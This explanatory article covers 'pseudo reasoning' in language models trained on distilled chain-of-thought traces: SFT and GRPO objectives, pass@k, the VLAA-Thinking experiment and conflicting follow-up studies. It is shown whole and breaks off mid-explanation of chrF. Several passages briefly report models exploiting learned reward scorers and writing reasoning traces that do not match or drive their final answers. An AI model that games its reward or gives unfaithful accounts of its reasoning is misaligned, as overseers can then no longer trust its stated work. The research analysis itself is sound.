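# Pseudo Reasoning in Language Models Fine-Tuned on Long Chain-of-Thought Traces

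## How language models are trained to imitate reasoning

A language model is a program that predicts text. Many current models write out their working before they answer a question, and many of these, especially the smaller ones, learned to do this by imitation. Developers collected worked solutions from a stronger model and trained a weaker one to reproduce them. The method is inexpensive and raises test scores, but critics say it produces pseudo reasoning, which is text that has the form of reasoning but lacks some expected property, such as true steps. Judging this criticism requires knowing what the training measures.

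### Tokens and traces

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. To generate text, software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce a different solution on every run.

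A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Each step becomes part of the input for the tokens after it, so a later step can use an earlier result. The reasoning trace is all the text before the final answer. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) reserve the term "long chain of thought" for unusually long traces in which the model branches into several approaches, backtracks to an earlier point when one fails, and checks its intermediate results and fixes the mistakes it finds. For example, a short solution to an algebra problem goes straight from the equation to the root, while a long one may try a substitution, abandon it, try factoring instead, and then put the root back into the equation. The average mathematics example in the training set that the Chinese company DeepSeek describes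 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is about 6,100 tokens long, which is several pages.

### The distillation pipeline

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. To distill reasoning traces, developers start with problems whose answers they already have. Yeo and colleagues used 7,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The teacher then attempts each problem many times. Yeo and colleagues drew between 32 and 256 samples per problem from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model. A program compares each sample's final answer with the known answer and discards the samples that disagree, a procedure called rejection sampling. The student then trains on the remaining traces, each paired with its problem.

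DeepSeek followed the same procedure on a larger scale and also filtered for readability, removing traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. Where no simple rule could compare two answers, DeepSeek gave the question, a reference answer and the sampled response to another of its models, which labelled the response correct or incorrect. The published prompt for this model mentions the reasoning process as well as the conclusion, so the filter did not always check the answer alone, but the reference answer was the only standard the model was given for judging the response.

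Training on long traces appears to improve accuracy more than training on short solutions. When Yeo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a base model without instruction training, on long traces from QwQ, its accuracy passed 70% on a standard set of 500 MATH problems and was still improving after 3.5 billion tokens. The same model trained on short solutions levelled off below 55%. However, the short solutions came from a different teacher, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

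### What the fine-tuning loss measures

The last step of the pipeline is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training that raises the probability the student gives to each next token of the example texts. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, define the quantity to minimise, the loss, as an average over the training examples. One example contributes

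$$-\Big[\log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the problem, and $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the target text, a trace followed by its answer. Each $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the student, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to one target token given the problem and all earlier target tokens. The loss is zero only if the student assigns every target token a probability of 1.

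Suppose a problem asks how many pens there are in 7 boxes of 12, and the teacher's trace is "12 × 7 = 74. Wait, 12 × 7 = 84." If every word, number, sign and punctuation mark is one token, the trace has 14 tokens and the loss has 14 terms. If the student gives "Wait" and "84" a probability of 0.2 each where they occur, each adds −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, to the loss. Raising either probability to 0.8 lowers the total by about 1.39. The formula doesn't distinguish "84", the result on which the solution depends, from "Wait", a turn of phrase. It also trains the student to copy the wrong product, "74".

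*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from the gradient, which determines how training changes the student. The gradient for a target token depends only on the probability the student already gives that token, so the loss weights all tokens equally, although only a small fraction of them determine whether a solution is correct. As *VCORE* (2025) points out, uniform weighting gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss. This makes it the natural default, even though it treats every token as equally informative and reliable.

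The loss weights every token equally, but tokens the student already predicts well add little to it. A student that can already multiply might give "84" a probability of 0.98, and that token then adds only 0.02 to the loss. The loss on "Wait" stays high because many other words could have appeared in its place. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) measured token losses after SFT on traces from two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Among the tenth of tokens with the highest loss, the most frequent were words that mark a transition in the argument, while routine calculation tokens had low loss. Much of the remaining loss therefore comes from predicting when such words appear. A student could reduce it by learning when a solution needs a second look, which is a real part of reasoning, or by learning how often its teacher says "wait", so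 a lower loss alone doesn't show which it has learned.

Some developers change how much each part of the text counts in the loss. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) excludes a first answer from the loss when it is known to be wrong but keeps it in the text as context, so that the student learns the correction without learning the error. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) averages the loss over the trace and the answer separately and gives the two equal weight, because in a plain average the long trace outweighs the short answer. Both methods still train the student to resemble the teacher on whatever text remains in the loss.

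### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model samples its own traces, so it needs no text to copy. A program scores the traces, and training makes high-scoring ones more probable. In DeepSeek's mathematics training, the score, or reward, was 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. The model received a further reward for putting its trace between the prescribed markers. DeepSeek left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

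The algorithm that DeepSeek used, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), judges each sample against others for the same question. It draws a group of $G$ outputs with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ and gives output $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose four samples on the pens problem end in 84, 74, 82 and 96. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct sample gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the correct trace and lowers that of the other three. If three samples had been right, each would have received +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. If all four get the same reward, every numerator is zero and the question contributes no signal.

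The advantages enter this objective, which training maximises:

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of output $i$ under the current model divided by its probability when the model sampled it. Clipping this ratio removes the incentive to change an output's probability too much in one update. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how much two probability distributions differ.

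Every token in a trace receives the same reward. Suppose a trace with the correct answer reads "10 × 7 = 60 and 2 × 7 = 24, so there are 84 pens." Both products are wrong, but the errors cancel, so the trace still earns the full reward. Training then reinforces the two false products along with the answer.

### Counting correct answers

Since a model's answers vary from run to run, researchers report probabilities. The probability that a single sampled answer is correct is pass@1, and the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct is pass@k. For a problem on which each independent sample is correct with probability $p$,

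$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p$ = 0.25, ten samples give 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.94. In practice nobody knows $p$, and inserting the observed share of correct samples into this formula gives results that are consistently too low, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed. Its remedy is to draw a larger number $n$ of samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the share of all possible sets of $k$ samples that contain at least one success:

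$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which 50 of 200 samples are correct, so pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is about 0.94. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that this estimate assumes each sample is an independent draw from the model for the same prompt.

The simple formula holds for a single problem but not for the average over a benchmark. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% at pass@1 on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, and 90.0% at pass@64. If every problem had a success rate of 79.8%, 64 attempts at a problem would almost never all fail. In practice, 64 attempts produced no correct answer for one problem in ten. A higher pass@1 after training does not necessarily mean that the model can solve more problems, because it may only be solving the same ones more often.

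### DeepSeek-R1 and the spread of trace distillation

Before releasing R1 in January 2025, DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by applying GRPO to a base model with no instruction training or supervised fine-tuning. During training, pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the count of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" in the traces rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became common only after about 8,000 training steps.

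R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek had human annotators rewrite some of them in a conversational style, used a language model to rewrite more in the same style, and fine-tuned on the results before further RL. The first-person style that many student models later copied was therefore partly a product decision. DeepSeek warned that the vivid patterns in these traces "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and may invite unwarranted trust.

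For distillation, DeepSeek used the pipeline above to collect about 600,000 reasoning examples and added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other tasks. It then used SFT alone to train six open student models from the Qwen and Llama families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, for two to three passes over the data. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen student reached 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for a Qwen base model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with RL for more than 10,000 steps. Even the smallest student scored 28.9%, against 9.3% for OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o. Distillation was already familiar, but DeepSeek supplied a strong teacher with public weights and evidence that training a small model on its traces could work better than a long, compute-intensive RL run, at least as measured by final answers.

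As of 2026, developers often combine SFT and RL with a third method, on-policy distillation. In SFT the student learns to continue the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own, including kinds of mistakes that were absent from its training. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the trace, the teacher assigns probabilities to each next token, and training reduces the divergence between the two models' probabilities. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li et al., 2026) describes the result as dense supervision on the student's own text, whereas SFT gives dense supervision on fixed text and RL gives a single score per trace.

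Developers order the stages differently. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained separate specialists with SFT and then GRPO, and merged more than ten of these teachers into one student by on-policy distillation, which replaced an earlier mixed RL stage. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) lists SFT, on-policy distillation and RL, in that order. Such pipelines now start by copying fixed traces, and the effects carry over into later training. Acikgoz and colleagues ran RL on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model after either SFT or on-policy distillation from the same teacher. The two sets of runs started at similar accuracy, but those that followed SFT ended at 33.4–36.8%, compared with 38.5–43.1% for those that followed on-policy distillation.

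The training that comes before distillation also matters. On-policy distillation alone brought the same student to 29.2%. With a short SFT warm-up and a teacher that had gone through more RL, the student reached 43.8%. But when the student went through RL first, its score dropped from 38.5% to 28.4% during distillation, even as its divergence from the teacher kept falling. This result comes from one pair of models and from on-policy distillation instead of SFT, but it shows that a model can become more like a good reasoner while getting worse at reasoning problems.

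### The unchecked steps

DeepSeek tried scoring individual steps with a process reward model but gave up on it for large-scale RL. A single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Labels from a model may be unreliable, and human labeling does not scale. A model under training also learns to exploit the weaknesses of a learned scorer. These practical problems explain why pipelines came to rely on final answers.

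This reliance has some basis, since a false step usually leads to a wrong answer and the filter then removes the trace. But the trace containing 60 and 24 would pass because its final answer, 84, matches the reference. The SFT loss would then measure how closely the student reproduces that trace, including its false products. Neither the filter nor the loss checks whether the steps are true or follow from one another.

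## What pseudo reasoning means and where the term came from

The term "pseudo reasoning" comes from research on vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *SFT or RL?*, reported that fine-tuning such models on traces from DeepSeek-R1 lowered their scores and left them less able to benefit from RL afterwards. They blamed "pseudo reasoning paths" that the fine-tuned models had copied from the expert model. They wrote that these paths resemble the "native" reasoning of a model trained with RL, but often contain prolonged, hesitant and less informative steps, and incorrect reasoning.

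Later passages of the same paper widen the definition. One describes a superficial pattern that may include "pseudo aha moments", phrases such as "wait" that only look like self-reflection. (In an "aha moment", a model stops and reconsiders its approach.) Another describes imitation that lacks generalizable reasoning skills. The definition therefore covers the text's origin, style and truth, as well as the model's performance on new problems. These properties don't always occur together. For example, a long, hesitant trace may be correct throughout. In the abstract of the journal version, Chen and colleagues no longer mention pseudo reasoning paths, but they keep the "pseudo aha moments" and conclude that only a minimal amount of SFT data is necessary.

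### Five failures under one name

Later work has used this label, or similar ones, for at least five different failures. One small problem is enough to distinguish them. A shop cuts a price by 20% and then raises the reduced price by 25%. By how much has the price changed overall? A price of 100 falls to 80, then rises by 20 to 100, so the overall change is zero.

| Failure | Invented trace | What is missing |
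|---|---|---|
| Surviving wrong path | "Minus 20% and plus 25% make plus 5%. The price rises by 5%." | A correct method, in some of the solutions the student still samples |
| Invalid steps behind a right answer | "A cut and a later rise always cancel out. The price does not change." | Trace validity |
| Empty reflection | "100 drops to 80, and 80 + 25 = 105. Wait, let me check. 80 + 25 = 105. The price rises by 5%." | A check that could find the error |
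| Copied form | "Let me break this down. First comes the cut, then the rise. Alternatively, I could look at it another way. The price rises by 5%." | Any step that works something out |
| Steps that do not affect the answer | "100 × 0.8 = 80, and 80 × 1.25 = 100. The price does not change." | Faithfulness, if the model gives the same answer whatever the steps say |

It takes many samples, rather than a single trace, to tell whether a wrong path has survived fine-tuning. Suppose that 40 of 100 sampled solutions add the two percentages before fine-tuning and 15 do so afterwards. Answer accuracy has gone up, but the student still sometimes uses the wrong method. The next section gives results from researchers who counted such paths before and after training.

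The second trace reaches the right answer from a false rule. If the shop cuts the price by 20% and then raises it by 20%, the rule again predicts no change, but the price ends at 96.

In the third trace, the model repeats the addition, which was already correct, but doesn't correct its mistake of treating 25% of 80 as 25. The word "wait" would have introduced a real correction if the trace had continued with "25% of 80 is 20". The fourth trace is closest to the original definition because it is hesitant and uninformative, and it gives the answer without any calculation.

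Nothing is wrong with the text of the last trace, so a researcher has to intervene to detect the failure, for example by changing the 80 to 60 and letting the model continue. If the model still answers "no change", it may have ignored the written steps, or it may have detected the planted error and corrected it without saying so. Such tests need further controls to tell which happened.

### Whether "pseudo" presupposes genuine reasoning

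The term "pseudo reasoning" implies a contrast with real reasoning, which Chen and colleagues distinguish by how a model learned to reason. They call the aha moments of their RL-trained models "authentic" because these models never trained on distilled traces. By this criterion, two models could write the same trace word for word, yet only one trace would count as real reasoning.

The origin of a phrase is also hard to establish. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start*, sampled 16 answers per question from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, and searched them for expressions such as "re-evaluate" and "re-check". The model already used them before any RL for reasoning. They then tested VLAA-Thinker, which Chen and colleagues had trained from the same model with RL alone. The frequency of these expressions rose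 slightly, from 6.07 to 6.59, while accuracy on the answers that contained them fell from 20.17% to 18.98%. The low accuracy counts against assuming that RL guarantees effective reflection. It does not show that reflection does harm, because a model may reflect more often on questions that it finds hard.

RL does not guarantee faithfulness either. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, gave VLAA-Thinker a ready-made trace with no content, so that it had to answer at once. On five sets of questions about spatial relations and counting, its accuracy changed by between −1.2 and +1.3 percentage points. The model was less certain without the steps, spreading its probability over more possible answers. These simple perceptual tasks may need little reasoning, but the result means that a model cited as an example of native reasoning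 can often do without its written steps. In Zhao and colleagues' own RL runs, accuracy rose while the traces increasingly disagreed with the final answers.

Kempt and Lavie (2026) go further in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, arguing on philosophical grounds that imitation and reasoning are not opposites. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity. They argue that this definition does not require understanding, so reasoning can be purely a matter of behaviour. A model that imitates a person thinking aloud can try an approach, read what it has written, correct itself and arrive at a result it did not have before. People also learn much of their reasoning by copying others, and adults often use rules of thumb without fully understanding the principles behind them.

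Kempt and Lavie respond to an objection from the management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg. Felin and Holweg argue that humans have causal theories that let them rule out what cannot happen, whereas a language model has only statistical regularities in its data and so cannot strictly deduce anything. Kempt and Lavie grant that simulated reasoning is brittle, lacks grounding and common sense, and can carry one wrong step through to the answer. But they reply that models that correct themselves have more capacity than the objection allows, and that it is fairer to compare models with ordinary people, few of whom reason like Aristotle or Newton.

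This reply shows that a copied trace can still be reasoning, but it defends only some of the traces in the table. Adding the percentages counts as reasoning under the behavioural definition, though it is bad reasoning of a sort that people also produce. The copied-form trace fails the definition because it produces no new information. Steps that the model doesn't use also fail, because the argument depends on the model getting information from its own output. Each failure can also be tested without agreement on what genuine reasoning is, since whether a step is false doesn't depend on whether the writer understood it.

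### The VLAA-Thinking experiment

Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether vision-language models benefit from the sequence that DeepSeek had used for R1, with SFT first and RL second. Their teacher was R1, which reads only text, so they needed a way to put images into words. They built their dataset, VLAA-Thinking, in six steps:

1. They collected images, questions and reference answers from nine existing datasets.
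2. An OpenAI model wrote a detailed caption for each image. For some datasets they added further information, such as the instructions from which a program had drawn the scene.
3. R1 received the caption and the question, and wrote a trace and an answer.
4. Another model replaced phrases such as "the caption suggests" with "the image suggests". The researchers dropped samples whose length changed by more than 15 words.
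5. A further model compared each answer with the reference, and the researchers kept only the matches.
6. They divided the data. Traces without reflective words went to the SFT set, and traces with such words went to the RL set, on the assumption that reflection marks a harder question.

The SFT set had 126,413 examples and the RL set 25,195. More than a third of the SFT examples came directly from LLaVA-CoT, an earlier dataset. One collection of geometry problems went only into the RL set because the captions for its diagrams kept describing things that were not in them.

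Chen and colleagues trained four student models, all Qwen vision-language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, on the full SFT set or on a subset of 25,000 examples. To study copied reflection, they also trained on 55,000 examples whose traces did contain reflective words. They tested the models on six benchmarks of visual mathematics and logic. For the RL stage, they used GRPO with a reward that covered numbers, multiple-choice letters, mathematical expressions, object locations and, through a separate scoring model, open-ended answers.

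| Student | Training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | None | 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | SFT, 25,000 examples | 21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | SFT, 55,000 examples with reflective words | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | SFT, 126,000 examples | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | GRPO | 35.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | None | 28.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 32.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | SFT, 25,000 examples, then GRPO | 19.8 |
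| Qwen2-VL-7B without instruction training | GRPO | 30.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B without instruction training | SFT, 25,000 examples, then GRPO | 25.7 |

SFT on 25,000 examples lowered the 3-billion-parameter student's score by about a third, and SFT on the full set lowered it by 60%. The 7-billion-parameter models lost about as much as the smaller ones. RL did not reverse these losses. Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct scored nine points lower after SFT and GRPO than it did with no further training. The version without instruction training lost less, and Chen and colleagues infer that SFT can damage the instruction-following ability that GRPO depends on. GRPO alone improved three of the four instruction-tuned models, while the smallest model's score went from 20.5 to 20.3.

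The researchers also tracked reward and response length while training Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO. A model that had first gone through SFT on 10,000 examples started with an average reward of about 0.20, compared with 0.05 for the model without SFT. By the end, the model without SFT had the higher reward, 0.5 compared with about 0.35. The model with SFT wrote the longest responses. Chen and colleagues conclude that SFT raises the reward at the start of RL but lowers the maximum the model can reach, because the copied traces constrain the paths it explores.

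The low starting reward of the model without SFT also has a simpler cause. The reward was zero whenever the program could not extract an answer in the required format, which the other model had already learned through SFT. The SFT model's lower final reward is harder to dismiss, because its benchmark scores were lower too. Even 5,000 SFT examples before GRPO reduced average performance by 13.5%, and doubling that number recovered only 0.8%.

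### Other explanations for the fall in scores

The experiment shows that SFT on this dataset harmed these models under this evaluation, but several features of its design leave open whether pseudo reasoning or something else caused the harm.

The teacher, R1, received captions instead of images. If a caption left out an angle needed to solve a geometry problem, R1 had to guess it or reason without it. The student then learned to describe images by copying statements that the teacher had based on text. One published example asks how many objects remain in a scene after removing all the balls. The trace counts correctly, but it also checks whether any other balls are "mentioned" and continues with "The image only refers to the sphere as a ball-like object." That sentence makes sense if it describes a caption, but makes little sense for a picture. A student that copies this style may learn to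 assert visual details without looking for them. That would be a serious failure, but it comes from converting images to captions, and a student would not necessarily learn it from a teacher that could see the images.

Some of the hesitancy may have come from the researchers' instructions. They told R1 to answer as if it were looking at the image and never to mention a caption. Where information was unclear, R1 was to write as though its view were limited, with phrases such as "It appears that...". The later rewriting is a smaller concern because the researchers asked for nearly identical text in that step. It mainly hid the remaining traces of the caption.

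The smaller SFT sets may also contain poor training examples because Chen and colleagues selected them by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a model that gave every token a probability of 0.5 would have a perplexity of 2. They computed it with two small Qwen models and kept the traces with the highest values because they expected harder examples to be more useful for training. But a trace can also have high perplexity because it is garbled, badly matched to its image or unlike anything the student model would write. The selection cannot account for the whole decline, since the full set, which included lower-perplexity traces, caused a larger one. It does affect the RL results, because every SFT set used before GRPO was selected for high perplexity.

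The results also don't show that copied reflection was the main cause of the lost ability. The student trained on 55,000 traces with reflective words scored 21.3, almost the same as the 21.6 of the student trained on 25,000 traces without them. If imitated aha moments were the main cause, the second student should have kept more of its ability. The traces were also divided roughly. A program searched for strings such as "wait", "again" and "check" anywhere in the text, so "against" would have counted as reflection. The example with the balls, which the appendix presents as part of the SFT set, contains the word "Wait", so either the filter missed it or the example is mislabeled.

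The 800-token cap on test responses may have added to the losses, because a model that reaches the cap before stating an answer gets no credit. SFT made responses longer, so the cap would have affected these students most. The published training traces are a few hundred words long and would mostly fit, which suggests that the cap mattered mainly when a response rambled or repeated itself. Chen and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

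Training was also unstable when the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on 25,000 examples, the same model and amount of SFT data as in the fall from 32.5 to 19.8. The loss jumped and the model collapsed, so they repeated the run until the loss curve looked normal. All SFT runs made about one pass over their data (190 updates for the smaller set and 985 for the full one). Longer training can change the outcome considerably, as a later section describes.

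Chen and colleagues did not grade the individual reasoning steps, and neither the main text nor the appendix gives the share of false steps in the SFT and RL groups. They counted four reflective expressions, but only in the models trained with GRPO alone. They also printed a trace from an SFT student, with the wrong steps marked in red, beside a better one from an RL student. In another example, the RL-trained model's trace has a mistake near the end. The definition's claim that pseudo reasoning is often incorrect therefore rests on selected examples, while the measured result is a loss of answer accuracy.

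### The synergy dilemma

Three months later, a second group removed several of these weaknesses. *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the student. To create a teacher, the researchers fine-tuned a Qwen2.5-VL model on 1,000 text-only traces from R1. The teacher answered each question in a large visual collection eight times, and the researchers kept the shortest correct response to each. The resulting 34,000 traces came from a model that had received the images as input and belonged to the same family as the student. At test time the models could write up to 24,000 tokens, and the scores are averages over four runs.

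| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average over five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 50.3 |
| SFT | 51.4 |
| RL | 55.1 |
| SFT, then RL | 51.4 |
| SFT and RL interleaved | 53.6 |
| SFT fading gradually into RL | 54.9 |
| SFT on a mixture of outputs | 54.0 |
| Merging the SFT and RL models | 54.3 |

SFT alone brought a small gain, unlike in the VLAA-Thinking experiment, where performance collapsed after SFT. RL after SFT added nothing to the average, which matched the other half of the earlier finding. The researchers suspected that the student had overfitted to the style of its SFT traces, but reducing SFT from four passes to one did not help.

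Another possible reason is that the RL stage reused the questions from the SFT stage. If the student already answers most of them correctly, it produces GRPO groups with equal rewards and learns nothing from them. But this cannot be the full explanation, because Wei and colleagues reused their questions in the same way and still saw gains.

The remaining rows show attempts to combine the benefits of both methods. In the interleaved version, the SFT loss applied only to questions the model never solved. In the gradual version, the model at first received a full external trace for such questions, then only the beginning of one, and finally none. The mixture combined the RL model's correct outputs with long traces for the questions it could not solve, and merging averaged the parameters of the two trained models. None beat RL alone, though the gradual version came within 0.2 points.

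The averages don't show that SFT affected easy and hard questions differently. The researchers sorted questions into five levels by how often the untrained model solved them in 16 attempts. SFT lowered accuracy on the easiest level and raised it on the harder ones, and at the hardest levels it gained more than RL did. Sorting by past success exaggerates such patterns, since a question that the model missed by bad luck will look easier on the next attempt. But this applies equally to SFT and RL, so SFT's advantage on hard questions is probably real. That advantage is hard to reconcile with the view that the student learned only a writing style.

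The writing style did change. On one benchmark, the SFT model wrote "wait" 249,091 times, while the untrained and RL models never wrote it. The SFT model's responses were also, on average, more than ten times as long as those of the other two. The RL model, which was the most successful, thus showed almost none of the reflection that Chen, Tu and colleagues had described as a product of RL.

Long responses also matter for the earlier experiment. When *Synergy Dilemma* limited responses to 4,000 tokens during RL after SFT, the share of truncated outputs jumped to 20% early on and training broke down, so it had to raise the limit to 16,000. A model that has learned to write like R1 can need a higher limit than an ordinary vision-language model.

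### Studies in which SFT before RL helped

Other researchers have obtained the opposite result, in some cases with the same student models. In *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained the four Qwen models that had done badly on VLAA-Thinking. The traces came from two Qwen vision-language models that were at least as large as the students and were given the images. SFT used about 50,000 traces, with three passes over the data, and RL used about 30,000 questions from the same source. The scores are averages over four visual mathematics benchmarks.

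| Student | No training | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | 33.0 | 31.4 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | 49.6 | 47.8 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 55.2 |

SFT improved all four students, and SFT followed by GRPO worked best for each of them. Starting with SFT added 1.0 point for the strongest model and between 3.3 and 4.5 points for the other three. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the benefit fell from 7.0 points for the weakest model to −0.1 for the strongest. Yu, He and colleagues attribute the trend to the supply of useful rewards. A weak model gets nearly every answer in a group wrong, so GRPO has no contrast to learn from until SFT helps the model produce enough correct answers, which a strong model can already do without SFT.

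Wei and colleagues had reported similar gains in May 2025, with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher. SFT followed by GRPO raised the average score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on four benchmarks from 49.5 to 55.7, and that of the 3-billion-parameter version from 40.0 to 50.8. In their experiments, the combination beat both SFT alone and RL alone. VLAA-Thinker models of the same sizes, trained only with RL, reached 51.7 and 43.3 on the same benchmarks. The two groups also used different data and rewards, so this last comparison is only suggestive. The two favourable studies are not fully independent either, because Yu, He and colleagues built their dataset following Wei and colleagues' approach.

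Yu, He and colleagues also found that higher training reward doesn't always mean higher test accuracy. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO, the reward kept rising while accuracy on separate benchmarks levelled off and then declined. Models without prior SFT earned higher training rewards than models with it, but their test accuracy was lower or about the same. A lower final reward after SFT, as in the VLAA-Thinking experiment, is therefore weak evidence on its own that a model reasons worse.

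The results conflict most sharply for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. SFT before GRPO raised its score by 1.0 point in a study by Yu, He and colleagues and lowered it by 3.7 in *The Synergy Dilemma*, although the teachers in both had seen the images. Yu, He and colleagues trained on short solutions from ordinary Qwen models, close to what the student would have written itself. *The Synergy Dilemma* used a teacher that had learned R1's long, branching style. Yu, He and colleagues also fine-tuned the student on traces from *The Synergy Dilemma*, which reduced its accuracy on general visual benchmarks more than the Qwen traces did. Their favourable result therefore counters the claim that SFT as such spoils RL, but it is weaker evidence about long R1-style traces, which were the target of the original criticism.

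Long text-only traces can still help a vision-language model. In *The Synergy Dilemma*, SFT on the 1,000 text-only traces from R1 raised the average to 52.5, more than the 34,000 visual traces did. The quality of the traces also mattered, since traces from a Gemini model for the same 1,000 questions lowered the average to 48.7. *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), which introduced the model ReVisual-R1, compared two text-only and two visual sets of traces on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The text-only sets substantially improved both textual and visual reasoning, and the model's developers then used only text for SFT before RL. They suspected that the existing visual datasets were too simple to teach complex reasoning.

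*From Narrow to Panoramic Vision* (2026) offers a different explanation. SFT on text alone increased the model's attention to the image when it answered visual questions, while SFT on visual traces left its attention close to that of the base model. On this account, the student learns a reasoning pattern from text that keeps its attention on the image, and the usual visual traces fail to teach that pattern. This would fit the caption problem in VLAA-Thinking, where a trace could refer to an image constantly without depending on it, but no direct test has yet connected the two findings.

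In their survey, Yu, Guo and colleagues call the benefit of SFT before RL "conditional rather than universal" and say that SFT can become harmful when the base model is already strong. They cite the experiments with the four Qwen models, but the only negative difference in the main comparison is −0.1, for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so those results are better evidence that the benefit vanishes than that SFT does harm. The evidence for harm comes from the studies by Chen, Tu and colleagues and by Chen, Yu and colleagues. SFT followed by RL has a better record in text-only models, and *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) found that RL progressed in much the same way after SFT on incorrect traces as after SFT on correct ones.

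The studies on both sides of this dispute mostly compare final answers. A higher or lower score after SFT and RL does not establish whether the student's steps are valid or empty. Yu, He and colleagues raised Qwen2-VL-7B's score from 39.1 to 50.2, but it is unclear from the score whether the student had abandoned its wrong methods or only used them less often.

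## Wrong solution paths that survive fine-tuning

Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) tested the claim that SFT gives a student model correct solution paths that the base model rarely or never sampled, but leaves old wrong paths likely enough to be sampled again. In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, they counted distinct paths before and after training.

### Counting distinct paths

The comparison covers released base and SFT models at three sizes. The base models had only been pretrained, and the SFT models are the ones DeepSeek distilled from R1.

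| Size | Base | RL only | SFT only | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Oat-Zero-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B |
| 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Oat-Zero-7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AceReason-Nemotron-7B |
| 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | SimpleRL-Zoo-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | AceReason-Nemotron-14B |

Each model wrote 256 solutions to every problem in AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, another American school competition. A program separated solutions with a correct final answer from the rest, then grouped similar texts within each set.

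The similarity measure, chrF, compares short runs of characters. Let $P$ be the share of runs in one text that also occur in a second, and $R$ the share of runs in the second that also occur in the first. Then

$$\text{chrF} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

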